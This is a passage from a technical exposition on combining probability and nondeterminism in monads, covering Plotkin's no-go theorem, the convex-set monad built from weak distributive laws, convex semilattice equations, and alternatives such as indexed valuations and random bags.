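For DP ⇒ PD, S is D, T is P, s is the fair coin and t is the binary choice. Plotkin's use of f₁ relies on s(x, x) = x, because f₁ merges two equal sets into a single set with probability 1. With f₂ he also needs t(x, y) = t(y, x), so that {b, a} counts as {a, b}, and with f₃ he needs t(x, x) = x. The three conditions about variables replace the steps in which he works back from a renamed distribution to the original.

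If the theory of D includes coins that always land heads, then the term x +₁ y equals x even though it contains y, which breaks one of the three variable conditions. The full statement therefore requires these conditions only within some class of terms that includes an equivalent of every term and is closed under renaming variables. The terms without such coins form one such class.

The first condition, t(x, y) = t(y, x), is commutativity of an operation, which is different from commutativity of a monad. Manes and Mulry proved in 2007 that if a monad has a theory in which each variable occurs exactly once on each side of every equation, it always has a distributive law with a commutative monad on the outside. P and D are both commutative monads, but both of their theories include idempotence, which uses x twice on one side and once on the other, so this construction doesn't apply to them.

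*Multisets*, collections that may contain several copies of the same value, do not have this problem. The multiset monad M has no idempotent operation, since two copies of x differ from one. Jacobs (2021) studies a law MD ⇒ DM in *From Multisets over Distributions to Distributions over Multisets*. Sampling two identical fair coins gives two heads with probability ¼, one of each with probability ½, and two tails with probability ¼. Renaming the sides beforehand makes no difference, because the multiset still holds two coins.

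Zwart and Marsden also prove a variant of the theorem in which T needs an operation with a neutral element, like 0 in addition, instead of an idempotent operation. Together with earlier work, including Klin and Salamanca's proof that P does not distribute over itself, these theorems settle whether the pairs most relevant here can be layered.

| Law | What it would combine into a monad | Exists? | Who settled it |
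|---|---|---|---|
| DP ⇒ PD | Sets of distributions | No | Plotkin |
| PD ⇒ DP | Distributions over sets | No | Varacca (without proof); Zwart and Marsden |
| PP ⇒ PP | Sets of sets | No | Klin and Salamanca |
| DD ⇒ DD | Distributions over distributions | No | Zwart and Marsden |
| PM ⇒ MP | Multisets of sets | No | Zwart and Marsden |
| MP ⇒ PM | Sets of multisets | Yes | Manes and Mulry |
| MM ⇒ MM | Multisets of multisets | Yes | Manes and Mulry |
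| MD ⇒ DM | Distributions over multisets | Yes | Jacobs |

In another version of the theorem, Zwart and Marsden drop the condition t(x, y) = t(y, x) and strengthen the conditions on variables. This version rules out a law DT ⇒ TD even when T describes an idempotent choice that treats "a or b" as different from "b or a".

The theorems do not cover a choice that looks up a stored setting. The *reader monad* describes programs that consult a fixed value, and for a single stored bit its operation x ∗ y means "x if the bit is 0, and otherwise y". This operation is idempotent, but looking up the bit twice gives the same answer, so (x ∗ y) ∗ (z ∗ x) equals x, whatever y and z are. The theorems apply only if a term equal to x contains no other variables. In the coin program, a choice between a and b that depends only on a stored bit cannot depend on the coin, so both groupings agree.

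### What the theorem leaves open

Beck's conditions are sufficient for a composite monad but not necessary. Zwart and Marsden prove that the list monad L has no distributive law LL ⇒ LL, settling a question that Manes and Mulry had raised repeatedly. Yet lists of lists do form a monad, as Bartek Klin pointed out to them. The construction uses one distributive law to combine lists with non-empty lists, then a second to allow the outer list to be empty. The resulting type is the same as LL, but the monad doesn't come from swapping two list layers.

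Zwart and Marsden report that Dahlqvist and Neves strengthened Plotkin's result in 2018 by showing that PD, the composite for sets of distributions, carries no monad structure at all. The no-go theorem for PD ⇒ DP does not by itself settle whether DP, the composite for distributions over sets, carries one. Even if it does, that monad structure might not contain P and D in any useful way, so a modeller would have no guarantee that components verified with one kind of uncertainty keep their meaning in the combined model.

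People who propose a new combination have good reason to test it on small examples first, because several published laws have turned out to be wrong. Manes and Mulry gave a law for lists together with two error codes, a and b. Under their law, a list that contains only an error becomes that error, a list without errors stays as it is, and any other list becomes a. Zwart and Marsden tested it on a list of two lists, the first containing just b and the second empty. Joining the lists first leaves only b, so the result is b. But simplifying each list first leaves b next to an empty list, so the result is a. Distributive laws also seem to be uncommon. Zwart and Marsden examined all 256 ordered pairs from a family of sixteen monads of trees, lists, multisets and sets. They found that 41 pairs have a law, 122 do not, and 93 remain undecided.

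A monad can still contain both kinds of uncertainty, as long as its values are something other than arbitrary sets of distributions. One could also give up an assumption that Plotkin's argument uses. Varacca and Winskel dropped the equation x +ₚ x = x and replaced D with *indexed valuations*. The alternative is to keep all the equations of P and D but drop the unit condition for D, which gives what Aristote and others call a *weak distributive law*. A set {a, b} that has probability 1 may then become the set of all mixtures of a and b, and lines 1 to 4 of the proof no longer imply that every distribution is a point.

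## Building the monad of convex sets

The coin program broke associativity because one grouping allowed the mixture ½a + ½b and the other did not. Allowing the mixture every time fixes this. A nondeterministic choice between a and b then becomes the set of all weighted averages of a and b, and in general an uncertain value is a convex set of distributions. These sets form a monad, the *convex-set monad* CP.

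### The definition

Mio and Vignudelli (2020), in *Monads and Quantitative Equational Theories for Nondeterminism and Probability*, define CP for any set X of plain values:

- The elements of CP(X) are the non-empty convex sets of distributions on X that are *finitely generated*. This means that each is the convex hull of finitely many distributions, all with finite support.
- The unit sends x to the set whose only member is the distribution that gives x probability 1.
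- A function f from X to Y acts on a set S by renaming the values in every member: CP(f)(S) = { D(f)(p) : p in S }.
- The multiplication μ flattens two layers into one. Its input is a convex set 𝒮 whose members are distributions over convex sets, and its output is the union of WMS(Δ) over all Δ in 𝒮.

WMS stands for *weighted Minkowski sum*. If Δ gives the sets S₁, …, Sₙ the probabilities r₁, …, rₙ, then

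WMS(Δ) = { r₁·q₁ + … + rₙ·qₙ : q₁ in S₁, …, qₙ in Sₙ }

In words, pick one distribution from each set in every possible way, and average the picks with the known weights.

For example, suppose one coin lands heads with a probability somewhere in [0.2, 0.4] and another with a probability in [0.6, 0.9]. A fair draw decides which to flip. The smallest chance of heads is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.4 and the largest is ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.65, so the weighted Minkowski sum is [0.4, 0.65]. The union in the definition of μ matters when the draw is also imprecise. If it picks the first coin with a probability anywhere between 0.5 and 0.75, the sums range from [0.4, 0.65] at 0.5 to [0.3, 0.525] at 0.75, and their union is [0.3, 0.65].

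Combining μ with the action on functions gives the same bind that failed for arbitrary sets. For convex sets, it no longer matters whether the chooser picks once per value or once per set. If two values lead to the same convex set, the average of two picks from that set is also in it, so one pick can replace both.

Each move of the robot crossing the road succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and bind lets the second move's probability differ between the kerb and the middle. This gives three extreme values to choose, one for the first move and two for the second. The eight combinations give seven different distributions, six of which are vertices of the resulting credal set. The chance of stopping in the middle now lies between 0.15 and 0.60, whereas one probability per move gave 0.18 to 0.48. The icy road has the value 0.60, which the bound of 0.48 missed. CP's bind is therefore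 sound for a chooser who reacts to where the robot stands, but it is loose if the probability is the same in both places.

A program can store each convex set as its vertices. Mio and Vignudelli call these the *unique base*, the smallest finite set of distributions that generates the convex set. Two elements of CP(X) are equal exactly when they have the same base.

Mio and Vignudelli also equip CP with a distance between credal sets, built from a distance between plain values, and prove that flattening never increases it. If heads and tails are at distance 1, the distance between two ranges of bias is the gap between their lower ends or between their upper ends, whichever is larger. Correcting the first coin's range to [0.2, 0.45] moves that set by 0.05 but moves the half-and-half mixture by only 0.025, to [0.4, 0.675].

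### Why the grouping no longer matters

In the program that flips a coin, forgets the result and then chooses, the first grouping gives the segment from a to b. In the second grouping, heads and tails each lead to that segment, and mixing the segment with itself gives the same segment. For any set S, the mixture r·S + (1 − r)·S contains S, because one can pick the same distribution twice. The mixture equals S for every r exactly when S is convex, so convex sets are the only ones for which flipping a coin and ignoring the result never makes a difference.

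The general proof of associativity uses the same idea. Take a set S followed by two steps f and g. If we group S with f, the chooser picks p from S, a distribution qₓ from f(x) for each x, and finally a distribution s(y) from g(y) for each y. The result is

Σ p(x) · qₓ(y) · s(y), summed over all x and y.

If we group f with g, the last pick can also depend on x, and the result is

Σ p(x) · qₓ(y) · s(x, y), summed over all x and y.

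Every result of the first form is also of the second form, since the chooser can ignore x. For the converse, let r(y) = Σₓ p(x) · qₓ(y) be the chance of reaching y, and for each y that has a positive chance, define

s(y) = Σₓ p(x) · qₓ(y) · s(x, y) / r(y).

With this s(y), the first sum equals the second. s(y) is also a permitted pick because it is a weighted average of members of g(y), which is convex. A chooser who forgets x can therefore match anything a chooser who remembers x can do, by randomising with the right odds. The proof uses convexity only to show that s(y) is permitted, and that step fails for arbitrary sets.

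The unit laws held even for arbitrary sets, so we only need to check that bind returns an element of CP. The same kind of averaging shows that the result is convex. Finitely many distributions generate it, because we can take them to be combinations of vertices.

CP contains both of the simpler monads. A component that uses only chance has a single distribution p, which becomes {p}. A component that uses only nondeterminism has a finite set A of options, which becomes the set of all distributions on A, so the nondeterministic choice becomes a Knightian choice. Both translations preserve the unit and bind, so engineers can run components of the same kind in sequence before or after translating them and get the same result.

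### Deriving CP from a weak distributive law

Researchers used convex sets in this way long before they had a systematic derivation. In her slides *Compositionality of Effects in Semantics and Automata Theory*, Petrişan describes the earlier constructions as made "by hand" and asks whether they are canonical in some sense. Goy and Petrişan (2020) answered this in *Combining probabilistic and non-deterministic choice via weak distributive laws* by proving that a weak distributive law DP ⇒ PD exists and leads to the convex sets. Here P is the full powerset monad, which includes infinite sets and the empty set.

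The law λ takes a distribution Φ over sets. For each set, it takes every distribution on that set, and then it mixes them with the weights in Φ:

λ(Φ) = { Σ Φ(A) · q_A, summed over the sets A : each q_A is a distribution on A }

In the supplier example, the buyer can use the law to divide the 0.7 for the list {A, B} between the two firms in any proportion, but the 0.3 for {A} has to go to A. For Plotkin's Ξ, which gives {a, b} and {c, d} probability ½ each, the result is a quadrilateral with corners ½a + ½c, ½a + ½d, ½b + ½c and ½b + ½d.

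Bonchi and Santamaria (2021), in *Convexity via Weak Distributive Laws*, derive a more general version of this formula from relations. A nondeterministic step from X to Y is a relation that links each x in X to its possible results in Y. Combining such steps with chance requires a rule for when a relation R links a distribution p on X to a distribution q on Y. A construction due to Michael Barr links them if some joint distribution on the pairs in R has p as its distribution of first components and q as its distribution of second components. Applied to the relation "A contains x", this construction links each distribution Φ over sets to exactly the distributions in λ(Φ).

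The construction succeeds if it respects the structure of D. Petrişan's slides list three properties to check:

1. The functor D, meaning its action on sets and functions, has to allow joint distributions to be chained. Suppose one joint distribution carries p to q and another carries q to r. Multiplying their entries for (x, y) and (y, z), dividing by q(y) and adding up over y gives one that carries p to r, so this holds.
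2. The multiplication of D has to allow layers to be traced back through a renaming. If one renames the values of p and then splits the result into a distribution over distributions, some split of p itself must become that one under the renaming. This also holds.
3. For the unit, a certain result should come only from a certain input. This is false. A fair coin with the same label on both sides always shows that label, although the coin itself can land either way.

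So λ satisfies all of Beck's conditions except the one for the unit of D. When a set A has probability 1, the formula gives all the distributions on A instead of just the point distributions, and the two agree only when A has at most one member. Goy, Petrişan and Aiguier (2021) point out in *Powerset-Like Monads Weakly Distribute over Themselves in Toposes and Compact Hausdorff Spaces* that Plotkin's argument depended on the condition for the unit of D.

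Dropping the condition has a price, because PD with its multiplication built from λ still isn't a monad. What remains can be turned into one by applying three maps in a row to a set U of distributions:

- The unit of D gives U probability 1.
- The law λ replaces this with the set of all distributions over the members of U.
- The multiplication of D averages each of these, which gives all mixtures of members of U.

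Together, the three maps form a map e that takes the convex hull of a set. For example, e sends the set of biases {0.2, 0.4} to the interval [0.2, 0.4]. Applying e again changes nothing, so e is *idempotent* (e ∘ e = e). To *split* e means to write it as a map π onto some smaller collection followed by a map ι back, such that ι followed by π changes nothing. Here the smaller collection consists of the convex sets, π takes the hull, and ι treats a convex set as an ordinary set. If λ had satisfied the missing unit condition, e would have left every set unchanged and the composite monad would have been PD itself.

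The multiplication on convex sets comes from λ. Applying λ gives distributions over the members of each set, and the multiplication of D averages each distribution. Because each set is convex, these averages are also members of the set, so the result is the weighted Minkowski sum. Restricting to non-empty, finitely generated convex sets gives CP.

The general theory behind this comes from *The Vietoris monad and weak distributive laws* (Garner, 2018). Gabriella Böhm and Ross Street had introduced several kinds of weak distributive law in 2009 for applications in quantum algebra. Garner chose the kind that drops a single unit condition and proved that splitting the idempotent always yields a monad. He also showed that a monad T on sets has a weak law TP ⇒ PT if its functor and multiplication have the first two properties above, and that this law is a full distributive law if the unit also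 has the third. His main example concerns topological spaces.

Garner's theory also gives a way to average sets of costs. The obvious method failed because averaging {£0, £10} with itself added £5. A *weak lifting* uses only the convex subsets, and Goy and Petrişan identify it with the convex powerset. Averaging the interval from £0 to £10 with itself gives the same interval, and averaging it with the interval from £20 to £30 gives the interval from £10 to £20.

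This answers Petrişan's question, with the qualification that Barr's construction is the only *monotone* one, meaning that adding options to a relation never removes a link between distributions. Bonchi and Santamaria show that this qualification matters in general, since the powerset monad has a second weak extension to relations that isn't monotone.

### Weights other than probabilities

Bonchi and Santamaria replace probabilities with weights from a *semiring*, a number system with addition and multiplication but not necessarily subtraction. An uncertain value assigns non-zero weights to finitely many plain values, and these weights no longer have to add up to 1. The weak law still divides each set's weight among its members. A set is convex if it contains every weighted combination of its members in which the weights add up to 1.

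The unit condition now depends on whether 1 can be a sum of two non-zero weights. If it can, the canonical law is only a weak one.

| Weights | Uncertain value | Is 1 a sum of two non-zero weights? | Convex sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural numbers | Multiset | No | All sets |
| Non-negative real numbers | Amounts of each value | Yes: ½ + ½ | Sets closed under weighted averages |
| True and false, with "or" as addition | Finite set | Yes: "true or true" is true | Sets closed under unions of two members |

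The first row shows why multisets have a full distributive law with P and distributions don't. The last row gives a repair for sets of sets, which also have no distributive law. Goy and colleagues apply the corresponding law for the full powerset monad to *alternating automata*, machines that choose a set of next states and then enter all of them at once. They use it to recover a known method for turning such a machine into an ordinary nondeterministic one.

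The theorem needs some conditions on the weights. One is that two weights can add up to 0 only if both are 0, which excludes negative numbers. Bonchi and Santamaria prove that a semiring meets all the conditions if it has this property and allows division by every non-zero weight.

### A machine-checked proof

Affeldt, Garrigue and colleagues (2020), in *A Trustful Monad for Axiomatic Reasoning with Probability and Nondeterminism*, checked a version of this monad in Coq, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. They did so because the axioms that Jeremy Gibbons and Ralf Hinze published in 2011 for reasoning about programs that use both kinds of choice had turned out to be inconsistent. One axiom allowed a coin flip to move from after a step to before it. In the matching game, this would let the adversary see the coin before naming a side. Gibbons and Hinze had not relied on the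 mistake, but their method would not have revealed it. Constructing a monad that satisfies the corrected axioms proves that they are consistent.

Affeldt and colleagues build the monad in two steps, without any kind of distributive law. Following a 2017 thesis by Kwok-Ho Cheung, they start with a plain set and freely add weighted averages, which gives the distributions on it. They then freely add a choice operation compatible with those averages, which gives convex sets of distributions. Each step is one half of an *adjunction*, a free construction paired with the operation of forgetting what it added. Adjunctions can be composed, and every adjunction gives a monad, so the monad laws follow from the construction. The Coq version also allows infinite nondeterministic choices, so its convex sets need not be finitely generated.

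As a small example, they prove that a program that flips a coin of any bias, then chooses true or false nondeterministically, and reports whether the two match is the same as one that only chooses true or false nondeterministically. This is the matching game with a visible coin. They also check Gibbons's treatment of the Monty Hall problem.

### What the side conditions exclude

Requiring the sets to be non-empty excludes components with no possible behaviour. Bonchi and Santamaria's monad includes the empty set, which helps describe the sequences of actions a system can perform. But a weighted Minkowski sum takes one element from each set, so if any branch with positive probability leads to the empty set, the whole sum is empty. A robot with a 1% chance of reaching a state that has no next step would then have no behaviours at all, and every upper bound on its failure probability would be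 trivially true. A modeller should represent a deadlock by an explicit outcome such as "stuck".

Finitely generated convex sets cannot have curved edges. Suppose a coin with a fixed but completely unknown bias p is flipped twice. The probabilities of two heads, one head and no heads are p², 2p(1 − p) and (1 − p)². As p varies, these points trace a curve, and every one of them is a vertex of the convex hull. The hull is therefore not in CP, but a larger set with straight edges can be. For example, the set of all distributions that give "one head" a probability of at most ½ has four vertices. It includes the whole curve, so it is sound, and its bounds on the probability of exactly one head are tight. But it also contains the distribution (½, ½, 0), which no bias or mixture of biases can produce. A polygon drawn inside the curve would be unsound because it would leave out some of the possible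 distributions.

The same condition excludes a nondeterministic choice of any natural number, which has infinitely many vertices. It also excludes a coin whose bias is known only to be strictly below 0.4, where 0.4 is an upper bound on the chance of heads but no largest chance exists. If the set of outcomes is finite, a modeller can allow curved sets by requiring only that sets be closed and convex. Bind then preserves closedness, and largest and smallest expected values still exist, but a finite list of vertices may no longer describe the set.

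One can't build CP by starting from the monad of finite sets, because the weak law λ doesn't always produce finite sets. For example, if the set {a, b} has probability 1, λ returns the infinite set of all distributions on {a, b}. Bonchi and Santamaria therefore start from the full powerset monad and restrict the result afterwards.

*Finite support* excludes the distribution of the number of coin flips until the first heads, because every positive whole number has positive probability. It also excludes normal distributions and most other models of continuous measurements. A modeller can cap the number of flips and add an outcome for "not finished", as long as the requirement counts that outcome as a failure.

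### What convexity hides

In CP, we can no longer tell whether a chooser committed to a pure option. Suppose a server holds two versions of a file, a and b, and an unknown rule decides which version each client receives. One design requires the rule to always pick the same version, while another also lets it flip a fair coin for each client. As sets of distributions, the designs are {a, b} and {a, b, ½a + ½b}. These sets have the same convex hull, so CP gives both designs the same meaning.

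Suppose that clients must nearly always agree, so either a or b must have probability at least 0.99. The first design meets this requirement, but the second may not. An engineer who tests only the vertices of the common hull will accept both designs, which is unsound, while one who tests every distribution in the hull will reject both.

A requirement avoids this problem if the distributions that meet it form a convex set. This holds for "the probability of stopping in the middle is at most 0.6", since mixing two distributions that meet the bound gives another that meets it, but not for "either a or b has probability at least 0.99". Recording the chosen version in the outcome doesn't solve the problem. The record shows which version a client received in each run, but the set still contains every mixture of the two records, so the set doesn't determine whether the rule picks the same version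 every time.

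## Reasoning with equations and choosing which one to give up

CP gives the two file-server designs the same meaning. One can show this without working out either set of distributions, by using equations to rewrite one description into the other, as in school algebra. Engineers do this whenever they simplify a program and assume that it still does the same thing, and they can simplify more when they have more equations to rely on. But some equations that look harmless would make an unknown choice equal to a fair coin flip, so every model of both kinds of uncertainty must give up at least one of them.

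### The equations

The expressions use two kinds of operation. Nondeterministic choice between x and y is x ⊕ y, which Zwart and Marsden write as x ∨ y. As before, x +ₚ y means "x with probability p and otherwise y", where p lies strictly between 0 and 1. A *convex semilattice* is a set with operations that satisfy seven equations:

| Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| (x ⊕ y) ⊕ z = x ⊕ (y ⊕ z) | The grouping of the options doesn't matter. |
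| x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x | The order of the options doesn't matter. |
| x ⊕ x = x | Listing an option twice changes nothing. |
| (x +ᵣ y) +ₚ z = x +ₚᵣ (y +ₛ z), where s = p(1 − r)/(1 − pr) | Only the overall probabilities matter, not the order of the flips that produce them. |
| x +ₚ y = y +₁₋ₚ x | Swapping the sides of a coin swaps their probabilities. |
| x +ₚ x = x | A coin flip that leads to the same outcome either way changes nothing. |
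| x +ₚ (y ⊕ z) = (x +ₚ y) ⊕ (x +ₚ z) | If only one side of a coin leads to a choice, the chooser can just as well decide before the flip. |

The equations for ⊕ alone define a *semilattice*, and the equations for +ₚ alone describe weighted averages. *Distributivity*, the equation in the last row, relates the two operations. In CP, S ⊕ T is the convex hull of the union of S and T, and S +ₚ T is their weighted Minkowski sum.

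The mirror image of distributivity, x ⊕ (y +ₚ z) = (x ⊕ y) +ₚ (x ⊕ z), is not in the table and is false in CP. On the left side, the chooser picks between x and a coin flip before seeing how the coin lands, while on the right side the chooser sees the coin first. Suppose that x costs £5, y costs £10, z costs nothing and the coin is fair. The expected cost on the left is £5 whichever option the chooser takes. On the right it can be as low as £2.50, if the chooser takes x instead of y but accepts z, or as high as £7.50.

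### Where convexity comes from

None of the seven equations mentions convex sets, yet together they imply that a choice between x and y already includes every mixture of the two:

1. x ⊕ y = (x ⊕ y) +ₚ (x ⊕ y), because a coin flip with the same outcome on both sides changes nothing.
2. This equals ((x ⊕ y) +ₚ x) ⊕ ((x ⊕ y) +ₚ y), by distributivity.
3. This equals (x +ₚ x) ⊕ (y +ₚ x) ⊕ (x +ₚ y) ⊕ (y +ₚ y), by distributivity in each half.
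4. This equals x ⊕ y ⊕ (x +ₚ y) ⊕ (y +ₚ x), after simplifying and reordering.

The result in line 4 has x +ₚ y among its options, so listing it once more changes nothing. Therefore

x ⊕ y = x ⊕ y ⊕ (x +ₚ y)

for every p. Mio and Vignudelli call this the convexity equation and stress that it depends on distributivity. Line 1 is the program that flips a coin, forgets it and then chooses. Anyone who objects to convexity therefore has to reject an equation used in the derivation, and the obvious candidates are x +ₚ x = x, x ⊕ x = x and distributivity.

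### Proving every true equation

In *Presenting convex sets of probability distributions by convex semilattices and unique bases*, Bonchi, Sokolova and Vignudelli (2020) prove that every equation true in CP can be derived from the seven. Two expressions describe the same convex set exactly when one can rewrite the first into the second using only these equations. The theory of convex semilattices is then said to *present* the monad CP. They had already proved this theorem in 2019, and their later proof is based on extreme points.

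The extreme points, or vertices, of a convex set form its unique base. To prove that the base is unique, Bonchi and colleagues suppose that there are two, each with no member that is a mixture of the rest. A member d of the first base is then a mixture of members of the second, each of which is a mixture of members of the first. Substituting gives an equation of the form d = α·d + (1 − α)·e, where e is a mixture of the members of the first base other than d. Since e can't equal d, α must be 1. Every member of the second base that contributes to d must therefore equal d, so d belongs to both bases.

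This gives every expression a standard form. For example, let a, b and c stand for a robot going left, going right and waiting, and consider

((a ⊕ b) +½ c) ⊕ c ⊕ (a +¼ c).

1. Use distributivity to move all choices to the outside. This gives (a +½ c) ⊕ (b +½ c) ⊕ c ⊕ (a +¼ c).
2. Write each option as a distribution on a, b and c. The options are (½, 0, ½), (0, ½, ½), (0, 0, 1) and (¼, 0, ¾).
3. Remove every option that is a mixture of the others. Here (¼, 0, ¾) lies halfway between (½, 0, ½) and (0, 0, 1), so the convexity equation allows us to delete a +¼ c.
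4. None of the remaining options is a mixture of the other two, so they are the extreme points, and the standard form is (a +½ c) ⊕ (b +½ c) ⊕ c.

Suppose another engineer specifies the robot as (a ⊕ b ⊕ c) +½ c. The robot flips a coin, does any one of a, b or c on heads, and waits on tails. Distributivity turns this into the same three options, so the specifications are equivalent.

The standard form can be much longer than the original expression. An even mixture of ten choices, each between two outcomes that occur nowhere else, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 extreme points. Extreme points can also disappear when outcomes are merged. In an example from Bonchi and colleagues, a set has the extreme points ½x + ½y, ½x + ½z and z. Renaming both x and y to a, and z to b, turns these into a, ½a + ½b and b, and ½a + ½b is no longer extreme because it lies between a and b. A program that stores extreme points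 should therefore remove redundant ones after each renaming. It doesn't need to handle the infinitely many points between them, because Bonchi and colleagues also prove that combining the extreme points and taking the hull gives the correct result for uncertain steps in sequence.

### The collapse

Engineers often want to swap two steps that do not use each other's results. For a fair coin flip and a nondeterministic choice, this requires a *commuting law*:

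(s ⊕ t) +½ (u ⊕ v) = (s +½ u) ⊕ (t +½ v)

In the matching game, s, t, u and v stand for the four combinations of coin result and named side, with s and v the matches and t and u the mismatches. On the left of the law, the adversary sees the coin before naming a side, and on the right it names a side first. The two games have different chances of a match, so the law is false in CP.

Adding it to the other equations would be disastrous. Liell-Cock and Staton give a derivation, already known in the literature, with five steps:

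| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| t ⊕ u = (t ⊕ u) +½ (t ⊕ u) | x +½ x = x |
| = (t ⊕ u) +½ (u ⊕ t) | ⊕ is symmetric |
| = (t +½ u) ⊕ (u +½ t) | Commuting law |
| = (t +½ u) ⊕ (t +½ u) | +½ is symmetric |
| = t +½ u | x ⊕ x = x |

Every nondeterministic choice would then be a fair coin flip. If t is a safe landing and u a crash, the upper bound on the probability of a crash would drop from 1 to ½ without any evidence about the chooser. Liell-Cock and Staton compare this to the Eckmann–Hilton argument, a result in algebra that two operations that respect each other in this way are the same.

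The derivation uses neither associativity nor distributivity, so changing those equations doesn't block it. The commuting law also implies both distributivity and its mirror image, because one can replace t with t +½ t or t ⊕ t and apply the law.

Even the mirror image alone is too much to add to a convex semilattice. Start from (x +½ y) ⊕ (x +½ y), which equals x +½ y, and use the mirror image to split the second copy. Simplifying with distributivity then gives

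x +½ y = (x +¾ y) ⊕ (x +¼ y).

A fair coin would be equal to an unknown choice between a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and one that lands heads 25% of the time. Repeating the argument on shorter intervals makes all coins equal, as long as they can land on either side.

### What each repair keeps

Besides CP, two constructions avoid the collapse. One uses sets of indexed valuations, and the other uses random *bags*, which are distributions over multisets. Each gives a different meaning to x ⊕ y, and so makes different equations true.

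| Equation | Convex sets (CP) | Sets of indexed valuations | Random bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| x +ₚ x = x | Yes | No | Yes |
| x ⊕ x = x | Yes | Yes | No |
| x +ₚ (y ⊕ z) = (x +ₚ y) ⊕ (x +ₚ z) | Yes | Yes | No |
| x ⊕ (y +ₚ z) = (x ⊕ y) +ₚ (x ⊕ z) | No | No | Yes |
| (s ⊕ t) +½ (u ⊕ v) = (s +½ u) ⊕ (t +½ v) | No | No | No |

None of them satisfies the commuting law. Giving up an idempotence equation blocks the five-step derivation and allows a distributive law between the two monads, but it doesn't make steps interchangeable. Liell-Cock and Staton point out that indexed valuations and random bags both come from distributive laws between commutative monads, yet neither resulting monad is commutative. Their proposal, which names each unknown, keeps a version of every equation.

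**Convex sets.** CP gives up only the commuting law and what follows from it. In return, its users can ignore unused coin flips and repeated options, and its bounds hold even if the chooser sees every earlier coin flip. Losing the commuting law matters when the chooser sees none of them. Suppose that one of a factory's two machines is broken, nobody knows which, and an inspector flips a fair coin to decide which machine to check. The fault doesn't depend on the coin, so the inspector finds it with probability ½. A CP model gives this answer if it puts the fault before the coin flip. If the coin flip comes first, the model allows the fault to depend on the coin, so the broken machine could always be the one the inspector doesn't check, and the guaranteed chance of finding the fault drops to 0, a sound but useless bound.

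Varacca and Winskel's indexed valuations are lists of weighted outcomes in which entries stay separate even if they have the same outcome. A coin with *a* on both sides gives two entries for *a*, each with weight ½, which differs from a single entry with weight 1. Erasing the labels in Plotkin's proof therefore no longer produces a set that has probability 1, and the contradiction disappears. Nondeterministic choice is the ordinary union of sets, which need not be convex.

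The two groupings of the coin program now agree. Each gives three possibilities: both entries lead to a, both lead to b, or one leads to each. This also solves the file-server problem, because {a, b} and {a, b, ½a + ½b} remain different. An engineer who checks that clients nearly always agree can accept the first design and reject the second.

With indexed valuations, an unused coin flip can change the meaning of a program. Suppose the program for the accepted design also flips a coin for an unrelated log entry, just before the choice of version. The model then lets the choice depend on that coin, so it includes the possibility with one entry for each version, and the design fails the check even if the real rule ignores the coin. Indexed valuations can also grow very large. After 20 fair flips, the distribution of the number of heads has 21 possible values, but the indexed valuation has 2²⁰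 entries, or more than a million.

Liell-Cock and Staton list indexed valuations as satisfying the mirror image of distributivity instead of distributivity. This appears to be a slip for sets of indexed valuations, because the two sides of the mirror-image law can differ. If x, y and z are different outcomes, x ⊕ (y +½ z) has two members, while (x ⊕ y) +½ (x ⊕ z) has four.

In the random bags model, x ⊕ y means that both x and y happen, and the model collects the results in a multiset. The construction depends on Jacobs's law MD ⇒ DM, which Dash and Staton found independently. If a firm sends a parcel with each of the two couriers, both parcels are on time with probability 0.54, exactly one with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42, and neither with probability 0.04.

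Jacobs's proof involves a lot of combinatorics, because several ordered results can lead to the same multiset, as in the sum for "exactly one". Kozen and Silva avoid this by starting with lists, for which the probability of a result is just a product. They then apply the *Parikh map*, which discards the order of a list and keeps only how often each value occurs. Every multiset comes from some list, and discarding the order is compatible with all the operations involved, so the equations for lists also hold for multisets.

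Random bags suit questions about how many results there are. In the supplier database, the expected number of suppliers is 1 + 0.7 = 1.7. Random bags also preserve independence, which sets lose by merging duplicates. But they give the wrong answer if only one of the options will happen. Suppose a robot will use one of two motors, each of which works with probability 0.6. Even if we don't know which motor it will use, the robot works with probability 0.6. The corresponding random bag contains the results for both motors, and at least one works with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. This figure is too high for the robot, which can't switch to the other motor if the first fails. Listing a third identical motor would raise the figure to 0.936, although the robot would still work with probability 0.6.

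### Equivalence by polynomial algebra

Ong and Kozen use random bags to model angelic nondeterminism. They study finite automata that read strings of letters. An automaton can be pictured as a group of agents that starts with one agent. At a choice state, an agent makes copies of itself and sends one to each successor. At a probabilistic state, it moves to one successor at random, independently of the other agents. Each agent records the letters it passes and accepts or rejects its string. The meaning of the automaton is a distribution over multisets of accepted strings. Ong and Kozen also define a language of expressions for these automata, *probabilistic Kleene algebra*, with choice (written &), probabilistic choice, sequencing and loops. Every loop has to read at least one letter, which rules out infinitely many copies.

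This model can distinguish systems that accept each individual string with the same probability. Suppose one automaton accepts both "a" and "b" with probability ½ and otherwise accepts nothing, while another accepts exactly one of the two strings, each with probability ½. Both automata accept each string with probability ½, but only the first ever accepts both strings together.

Ong and Kozen prove that an algorithm can always decide whether two such automata, or two expressions, have the same meaning. They represent nondeterministic choice by multiplication and probabilistic choice by weighted addition, with 1 standing for the empty multiset. The automata in the example correspond to the polynomials ½ab + ½ and ½a + ½b. Two fair coins become

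(½h + ½t)² = ¼h² + ½ht + ¼t²,

where h² stands for two heads. Distributing multisets over distributions is then literally the rule for multiplying out brackets. The missing idempotence is equally easy to see, because h² is not the same polynomial as h.

For a finite automaton, the polynomials have one variable per state. The algorithm builds up an *ideal*, a set of polynomials closed under addition and under multiplication by any polynomial. At each step it either enlarges the ideal or stops. Hilbert's basis theorem guarantees that the algorithm ends, because an ideal in finitely many variables can't keep growing forever. The algorithm checks whether a polynomial already belongs to the ideal by repeated division, using a *Gröbner basis*, a set of generators that makes this test work. Gröbner bases can become enormous as the number of variables grows, so the method may be impractical for large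 automata. The method also gives no worst-case bounds against an adversary, since & creates copies instead of letting the adversary choose.

### Adding a way to stop

The seven equations have no expression for a system that stops or gets stuck. Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli (2020), in *Combining Nondeterminism, Probability, and Termination*, add a constant ★ for this and study three sets of equations it might satisfy. For each set, they find the corresponding monad and prove that the equations are complete for it.

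The choice of which equation to give up has large effects. Suppose a robot crosses the road with probability 0.99 and otherwise gets stuck, written x +ₚ ★ with p = 0.99.

| Equations for ★ | Chance of crossing | Chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
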